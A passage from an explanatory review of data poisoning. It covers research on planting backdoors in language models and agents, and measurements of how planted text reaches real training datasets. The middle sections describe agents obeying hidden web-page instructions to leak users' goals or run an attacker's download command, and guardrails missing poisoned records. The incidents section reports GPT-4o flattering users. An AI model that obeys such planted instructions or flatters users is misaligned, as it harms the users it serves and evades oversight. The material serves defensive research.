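|---|---|---|
| Writing nonsense | Yes | Nonsense in up to 100% of answers when the trigger was present |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
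| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly counteracts the backdoor that failed, but it contains little that would correct the other three behaviours. The backdoor may also have failed partly because the models had limited ability. With the trigger present, they often gave incoherent answers to harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might learn the intended behaviour.

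The nonsense backdoor also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is little more than twice the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so they could not tell whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data mattered.

The kettle maker would be most interested in the product preferences, which need no trigger and affect everyone who asks. The team planted a preference within each of 50 pairs of products, such as two brands of printer, along with 50 false factual comparisons. If the 100 comparisons shared the poison equally, each received about a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one favouring each brand, so it shows that the model leaned towards a brand but not how often it would recommend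 that brand in a normal conversation.

### Teaching an agent a harmful command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more dangerous behaviour. The team pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted command would download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

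Some of the poison consisted of fake conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. The rest was ordinary documents, such as forum answers and software release notes, which stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. In one version of the attack, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so the company's own staff would supply it. The team gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. For the largest agent, the success rate was 92.7% with the documents and 3.2% with the conversations. According to the team, later training changes how a model responds in conversation but doesn't correct a false belief about which command a situation requires.

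The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read. Even at 0.1% poison, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that reliably produced nonsense. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. This experiment also doesn't show whether that number stays constant for commands as training data grows, because all three models trained on the same amount of data.

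The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. For the file-path trigger, the success rate rose with agent size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which planted preferences in public discussions, found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning.

### Poison that never states its target

A developer who learned of a planted rule could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response without including either in the training data, so searching for them would find nothing. They meant the method as a defense for dataset owners, who could later give someone else's model the secret prompt to check whether it was trained on their data.

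Training on any text moves a model's weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. The method first calculates the gradient *g*ₛ that would teach the model the secret response. It then searches for a different text whose gradient *g*ₚ points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(*g*ₛ, *g*ₚ) = (*g*ₛ · *g*ₚ) / (‖*g*ₛ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖).

A value of 1 would mean that a small training step on the substitute text moves the weights in the same direction as a step on the secret. Text can't change gradually, so the search adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position and then samples tokens from those probabilities.

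The team trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The probability that an unpoisoned model would by chance match the secret responses as well as the largest model did was about 10⁻⁵⁵. However, a response token counted as a match if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, out of about 49,000. The result is convincing evidence that the model had trained on the data, but not that an attacker could make it produce a particular response.

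The method also assumes that the attacker knows how the target model divides text into tokens and has a similar model for calculating gradients, though poison made for one model size also worked on others. The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. A developer who filtered the corpus for quality would probably remove them all.

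### How a tampered web page becomes a backdoor

Agent developers often run a strong "teacher" model on websites or with software tools, record its actions, and fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the records. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could poison the student by changing only the teacher's input. Most of the team worked at the software company ServiceNow or at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

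Suppose the kettle maker wants to know what each customer is trying to buy. It could proceed as follows:

1. The kettle maker adds a notice to its product page that people can't see but agents can read. The notice tells agents to send the user's goal to the company's server before continuing.
2. A teacher visits the page while collecting data, obeys the notice and then finishes its task.
3. The developer keeps the record because the task went well.
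4. The student trains on the record and learns to send the user's goal whenever it meets the notice.

The first two steps are an ordinary prompt injection. Training on the record carries the behaviour into every copy of the student.

Boisvert and colleagues tried this in two settings. In a simulated shop's customer service system, the attacker controlled the output of one tool, and 5% of the 4,000 training examples were poisoned. In the web setting, copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explored websites. Other copies worked out what task each record of this browsing could illustrate and discarded the poor records. Of the 54,000 that remained, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned.

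The customer service student leaked private data in 100% of tests, and the web student leaked its user's goal in 91.7%. Task success also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% in customer service and from 0.6% to 16.3% on the web, so a developer who looked only at task success would have seen an improvement.

The test showed the same hidden instructions to the student, so the student may have just obeyed them without having learned anything. Before fine-tuning, the instructions worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, so training on the poisoned records clearly made a difference. A student fine-tuned on clean records would be a better comparison, because that training might also make a model more likely to follow instructions it finds on a page. The attacker also needs the finished agent to return to a page or tool where the instructions appear.

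### Three ways to poison the same agents

The team compared tampering with the environment to two attacks that need more access. In one, a dishonest data supplier adds poisoned records directly to the fine-tuning data. In the other, the attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.

| What the attacker controls | Customer service: poisoning rate | Attack success | Web: poisoning rate | Attack success |
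|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Some fine-tuning records | 2.5% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| The model before clean fine-tuning | 50% | above 90% | 25% | 100% |
| A tool or web page that the teacher uses | 5% | 100% | 2.3% | 92% |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. In customer service, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. The web attack needed at least 225 records to have any effect. The wording of the trigger also mattered. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a passage about website accessibility worked in 98% of web tests, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked in 8%.

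The results for the published model probably overstate how long a backdoor lasts, since a quarter or half of its original fine-tuning data was poisoned. A separate test applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks to a customer service model whose training data was 5% poisoned. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared during reinforcement learning, so the training did not penalize the leak.

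### What the guardrails missed

Boisvert and colleagues also ran four guardrail models, which look for harmful content, over the training data. For direct poisoning, none found more than 8% of the poisoned records in either setting. The model with the highest detection rate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, was also the least selective, and flagged 52% of the clean customer service records. Those records contain addresses and card details, which the model flagged whether or not anyone was stealing them.

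Guardrails often missed the poisoned records from the tampered environments, even though these contained the attacker's instructions and should have been easier to detect. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the poisoned web records without any false alarms, but it caught less than 10% in customer service. Two others found nothing in either setting. The team attributes these failures to the hidden instructions manipulating the guardrails as well.

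Filtering with the best guardrail in each setting would have left more than 370 poisoned records in the web setting and 158 in customer service. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that these would still be enough for an attack. Their case is stronger for customer service, where 100 directly poisoned records gave a 97% success rate. On the web, the attack only began to have a measurable effect at 225 records, and the team did not retrain the student on the filtered data.

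Guardrails that monitored the finished agent did little better. LlamaFirewall reduced the web attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and neither of the two guardrails tested had any effect in customer service. Sending data to a server can be a normal part of an agent's work, so a guardrail that checks one action at a time may not flag it. A defence that examined changes in the published model's weights detected every attack, but raised false alarms on 97% of harmless customer service tasks and every harmless web task.

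### Images that look right to people

Image generators learn from captioned images, and fairly few of these show any one subject. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns studied each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. As with user ratings on a narrow topic, the attacker has to compete only with images of the chosen subject and closely related ones.

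Their simplest attack paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs could make a model generate cats when prompted for dogs, but a person or an automatic caption check could easily find them. Nightshade keeps the caption truthful and slightly alters the pixels of a real dog picture. The picture still looks like a dog to people, but the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a cat.

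This attack needed fewer than 100 poisoned images. For Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image generator at the time, 50 were enough to create a high chance that a request for a car would produce a cow. Shan and colleagues explain that ordinary pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned pictures all push it in the same direction. The attacker needs an openly available image generator to alter the pictures, but no access to the target model.

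The effects spread to related subjects. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the model's pictures of dragons, so users couldn't avoid the problem by rewording their requests. When the team poisoned 250 subjects, the targeted attacks together amounted to availability poisoning, because Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies that ignore requests not to collect their work.

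### Removing the hidden changes

Once an artist has published a protected picture, a developer has plenty of time to find a way to clean it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) showed this problem with Glaze, a related tool from the Nightshade team meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy an artist's style. Glaze's second version made more visible changes to pictures, but in a test on one cartoonist's work, it gave no better protection than the first against copying methods designed to overcome it.

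Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, developed a tool that detects and removes the changes Nightshade makes to pictures. LightShed learns from public examples what these changes look like. It checks a new picture *x* for them, estimates the alteration δ, and subtracts it to recover *x* − δ. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster was a doctoral student, LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

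A new protection tool might make changes that LightShed hasn't learned. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need to learn a tool's changes. The researchers gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a simple text instruction to clean them. This defeated six kinds of protection in eight case studies and worked better than earlier attacks designed for particular tools.

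Nightshade is therefore much less likely to affect a developer who cleans its images than the original experiments suggest. Running an image-editing model over hundreds of millions of pictures would take a lot of compute, but a developer could first use a detector that needs less compute and clean only the pictures it flags. Cleaning wouldn't help against the false statements in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, because the poison there is the meaning of the text.

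## Measurements of how much planted content reaches real datasets

Most of the pretraining experiments began with poisoned documents already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure whether an outsider could put them there. They studied ten popular datasets and tested split-view poisoning and frontrunning, the two methods that the NSA and its partners later warned about.

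### Buying the domains behind a dataset

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites. This allows split-view poisoning, in which someone buys an expired domain on the list and replaces its images for everyone who downloads the dataset later. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

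Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the expired domains with the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Minimum share $1,000 would buy |
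|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The team found that on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, so some domains had expired before anyone could download the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would cost $60 a year.

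Owning these domains helps an attacker only if people still download the images. To test this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Some came from ordinary web crawlers, so the team counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To avoid poisoning any, the team had its server return an error message for every image request, which standard download tools skip. A notice on each home page offered to return the domain to its former owner.

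The team then tested, on its own copy of LAION-400M, whether changing only the images and not their captions was enough to poison a model. To make a model mistake a particular picture for an apple, for instance, they chose 1,000 images on purchasable domains whose captions contained the word "apple" and replaced them all with that picture. They tried this with ten pictures, each with a different label, changing 0.00025% of the dataset for each, and the attack worked for 60% of them. A similar attack made an image safety filter reject 90% of the harmless pictures the team had chosen.

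Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this method. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images. They found one in CC-3M, but it belonged to a domain speculator and returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but that check is less conclusive because about 175 million of the dataset's images had changed and the team could inspect only a sample of the domains.

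### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but frontrunning works because an edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy that developers train on. At the time of the study, Wikipedia took a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month.

The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed each time, and Wikipedia published its starting time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article *i*:

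*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev).

Here *t*₀ is when the coming snapshot starts, *t*ᵢ,prev is when the software copied the article for the previous snapshot, and *t*₀,prev is when that snapshot started. If the software reached the article on kettles five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues worked out past copying times from the edits each snapshot included. They expected to be able to time an edit to within an hour, on average.

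A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. To measure how quickly volunteers act, the team studied 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history and made no edits of its own. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Assuming the attacker timed each edit as well as possible, and counting doubtful cases as failures, the team estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. Across the other languages it tested, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many smaller editions are more vulnerable because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

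The 6.5% is better understood as the chance that one edit gets into a snapshot, although the paper describes it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. At that rate, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that editing limits and bans would probably stop anyone from working on that scale. An attacker interested in only a few articles could improve the odds by repeating an edit whenever a volunteer undid it.

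The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets about its findings. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which show whether an image has changed, and the team added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check them. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first published their results.

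### From a comment box to a training set

Both attacks depend on knowing which sources a dataset uses. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining dataset, and most of the rest are ordinary web pages, which an attacker usually doesn't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines whether an attacker could reach these pages by posting comments on them. Its method, HalfLife, estimates a comment's inclusion probability by multiplying three numbers:

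P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Each probability assumes that the comment has passed the earlier stages.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. It replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with its own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. It then ran software that removes menus and other clutter from a page to leave the main text, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

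Next, the team applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages survived filtering (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Removing duplicates made no difference. The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13% (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055), although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

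The filters apply to whole pages, so the wording of a comment seems to matter little. One comment that passed every filter claimed that there is no gravity in Australia. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which the team did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve the survival rate.

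### How many comments an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts to get *n* poisoned pages into the dataset. At *p* = 0.0013, an attacker would need about 192,000 attempts to insert the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

This estimate overstates the work in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker tries pages at random, including the 96.6% that have no comment section. On pages that have one, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so getting 250 comments into the dataset would take about 6,300 posts. An attacker who chose pages in English would probably need fewer.

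Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. To avoid harming anyone, the team posted only on its own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had forms open to people without an account. HalfLife also doesn't account for spam filters and other protections that run on a website's server, because they don't show up in a saved page. If these blocked nine comments out of ten, the attacker would need about 63,000 posts instead of 6,300. Common Crawl had already visited the sampled pages, and it might not return after the attacker posted.

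The threshold of 250 may not apply to comments either. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, much of it gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. The survival rates also come from short, readable comments, and long runs of random text would probably survive less often.

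The paper argues that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia (0.13% versus 0.067%), but the attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

An attacker can also pay to appear on other people's websites, but HalfLife shows that automated advertising is a poor way to poison text data. A page with advertisements usually contains an empty slot and a short program. When someone visits, the browser runs the program, which starts an auction among advertisers and fetches the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves pages without running their programs, so it usually saves the slot empty. HalfLife examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archives, found that 93% were empty placeholders, and found no text advertisements.

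Some other crawlers do run these programs, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% held the advertisement in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's text. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but all of it was stray code or topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show.

Crawls can also miss the articles on propaganda sites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), checked Common Crawl for the websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media. These websites load their articles with a program, and the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. But the network also circulates paid press releases as plain text. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening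 of one, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word, though it may have learned the text from another website. Paid text can therefore reach training data when it is part of the page itself. HalfLife excluded such sponsored articles because website owners choose or approve them, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, the HalfLife team planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

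| Planted text | Pages tested | Survived rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger with an answer to a harmful request | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| Trigger with random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger with a repeated question | 310 | 1.0% |

Rewriting removes strange strings but usually keeps a passage's meaning. It would therefore disable most backdoors with artificial triggers but leave the kettle maker's praise in about two-thirds of the pages. An ordinary trigger word, such as "kettle", would probably survive too.

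### What the planted text did to models

The team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to see whether such claims would change the models' preferences. It wrote short exchanges favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into web text from Dolma 3. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Afterwards, it fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples.

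The test used pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice. Models trained without poison did this 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after |
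|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, every model shifted towards the planted preference. At the lower poisoning rate, the larger models shifted further, perhaps because they were trained on more text and therefore on more poison. Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift from the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, a remaining shift of two or three points could be due to chance.

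The poison in these tests was a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. The team also tried the same exchanges without labels, which look more like real comments. These had almost as much effect before fine-tuning, but afterwards they had no effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

This result is weaker than that of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where planted preferences survived safety training even in larger models. Model size alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the teams also used different fine-tuning data and comparisons.

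For the largest model, even the lower poisoning rate of 0.001% amounted to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. With 4% of comments surviving, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments, even if no spam filter blocked any. Fine-tuning would then remove most of the resulting shift.

### Planted pages in real archives

HalfLife relies on simulated comments and a single pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead traced real material that opponents of AI had put online. Some opponents run crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Another tool, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers readable text and code with deliberate errors.

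The team checked eight sites that Reddit users had said were serving such material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. It stored nothing from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site used a program to load its text, as advertisements do.

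Zhang and colleagues then searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from earlier Common Crawl archives. One of those archives held 34 pages from Nepenthes. The team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages tested. At that rate, about one of the 34 pages would reach FineWeb, and the team found one. A single page is weak support for the 3.0% figure, since a true rate from about 0.1% to 15% could plausibly have produced the same result. But it does show that a planted page has reached a published training dataset.

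How much of Poison Fountain's text survived depended heavily on the filters. The filters of C4, an older web dataset, kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The same filters kept 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2%, respectively, of a random sample of raw web pages. HalfLife's estimate could therefore be many times higher or lower for a developer with different filters.

Small formatting changes also affected whether pages passed FineWeb's filters. When the team rebuilt the blogger's tarpit, 91.9% of its pages passed if their paragraphs ended with full stops, but only 16.4% passed without them. A website's owner can make such changes to a whole page, but a commenter controls only a few lines, which may be why GPT-4.1's revisions helped so little.

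Filters were even less effective against faulty code. The filters for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain samples they checked. The filters check that code is well formed but don't test whether it works correctly. However, StarCoder2 learns from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload Poison Fountain's code to one.

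State propaganda is present in much larger quantities. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 pages a year earlier. DFRLab cautions that a page in the archive may never be used to train a model. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Llama 3.1 to reproduce the site's articles. The model did reproduce an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that the archive had stored at least 17 times. This test can miss many of the pages a model was trained on, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

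Some of this material also gets through curation. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a curated Nvidia dataset, for pages from Pravda-linked domains. These pages made up 30 documents per million in the dataset's high-quality portion and only 2 per million in its low-quality portion. Most of them may be harmless, since Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda.

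The largest measured share of planted content comes from Chinese state media. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset, with state-scripted articles and material from a Communist Party app. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, closely matched this material, which is 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, 24% matched. The kettle maker could not publish that much, but there would also be far less other text about kettles.

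## Recorded incidents and what practitioners report

Planted text reaches real training datasets, but there are few publicly known cases of an attacker changing a deployed model this way. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is the clearest case of outsiders' input changing a major model, and it did not involve an attack. The table lists the best-known incidents and campaigns.

| Case | Who acted | What happened | Did a model's weights change? |
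|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | A chatbot posted abuse | Unclear |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spammers | They reported masses of spam as legitimate | Unknown |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Someone uploaded many altered copies of a malicious file | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Ordinary users | Their ratings contributed to flattery | Yes, without an attacker |
| Scale AI, 2025 | No known attacker | Work documents were open to the public | No tampering established |
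| Mercor, 2026 | Hackers | They stole data from a supplier | No tampering established |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern at the developer | He interfered with model training | Probably, but not through poisoned data |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Anonymous activists | They offered faulty code to crawlers | No known case |
| Reddit group, 2026 | Reddit users | A search summary repeated a false story | No known case |
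| Pravda network, 2025 | Pro-Kremlin websites | Chatbots repeated false claims | Not established |

### Users who tried to teach a system

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked like a young American woman. Within hours it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users to make Tay respond inappropriately.

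Some of Tay's posts involved no learning, because users had discovered that it would repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me". But eWeek reported that Tay went on to produce offensive posts of its own. Those would be a result of data poisoning if Microsoft's software had retrained Tay on users' messages. Tay might instead have stored users' phrases and reused them in other conversations, with no change to its weights. It might also have answered provocative questions badly, as a model trained on public posts could do on its first day.

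Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, the company's chatbot, but did not describe it. Tay is therefore good evidence that a group of users can quickly ruin a chatbot that adapts to them, but weaker evidence that they can poison a model's training.

The attempts on Gmail's spam filter were aimed more clearly at its training. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". A spammer who controls thousands of receiving accounts can label their own email as legitimate this way. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but his count doesn't show whether any of them made the filter let more spam through.

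According to a case study by MITRE, an American research organisation, security researchers at McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with antivirus companies. Some of the variants didn't run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family. The uploads could have distorted any detector trained on them. The uploader's motive is unknown, and someone testing the rewriting tool might have left the same traces as an attacker.

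### Flattery without an attacker

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. The company said in May that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

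In this case the ratings certainly changed the model's weights, because they were part of the reward used to train the update. How much they contributed is less clear, because the update also changed the use of newer data and of the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these effects. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

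The users had not coordinated, but many people like answers that agree with them. Across many ratings, a slight shared preference adds up, while preferences that differ between people tend to cancel out. A kettle maker who rated answers dishonestly would not have other users' ratings adding to the effect. The incident shows that ratings can change a widely used model, but nobody has documented a real attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where a few hundred ratings planted a chosen claim.

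Users noticed the flattery within days because it affected conversations on every subject. A slight preference for one brand of kettle would have been much harder to spot.

### Open documents and stolen files at data suppliers

Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies, used public Google Docs to manage work for Google, Meta and xAI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. The documents contained instructions, training data and other project material. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable.

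An outsider who found an editable set of instructions could have done more damage than a dishonest labeller, who corrupts only their own work. By changing a rule, the outsider could have led hundreds of honest people to label data wrongly. The investigation established that such access existed, but not that anyone had used it to tamper with training data.

The breach at Mercor, a start-up that pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was a deliberate attack. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library, and that Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The code was ordinary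 malware that collected passwords and access keys, not data poisoning, although some coverage called the library "poisoned".

Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The AI companies feared that the thieves had learned how the companies select and label data, information competitors would want.

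Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports any change to training data, but the breach could have made poisoning easier. The malware collected database credentials, which often let their holder change records as well as read them. Stolen labelling rules would also help someone write false examples that pass a reviewer's checks. Mercor's customers therefore have reason to check the data they received.

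In both cases, the danger came from outside the supplier or from the supplier's own carelessness. Experiments have studied dishonest labellers, but neither the coverage of these companies nor the surveys of practitioners include a confirmed case of a vendor's employee poisoning a customer's model.

### Sabotage by an intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese developer that owns TikTok. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and that online claims of damage to more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. The following month, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for eight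 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

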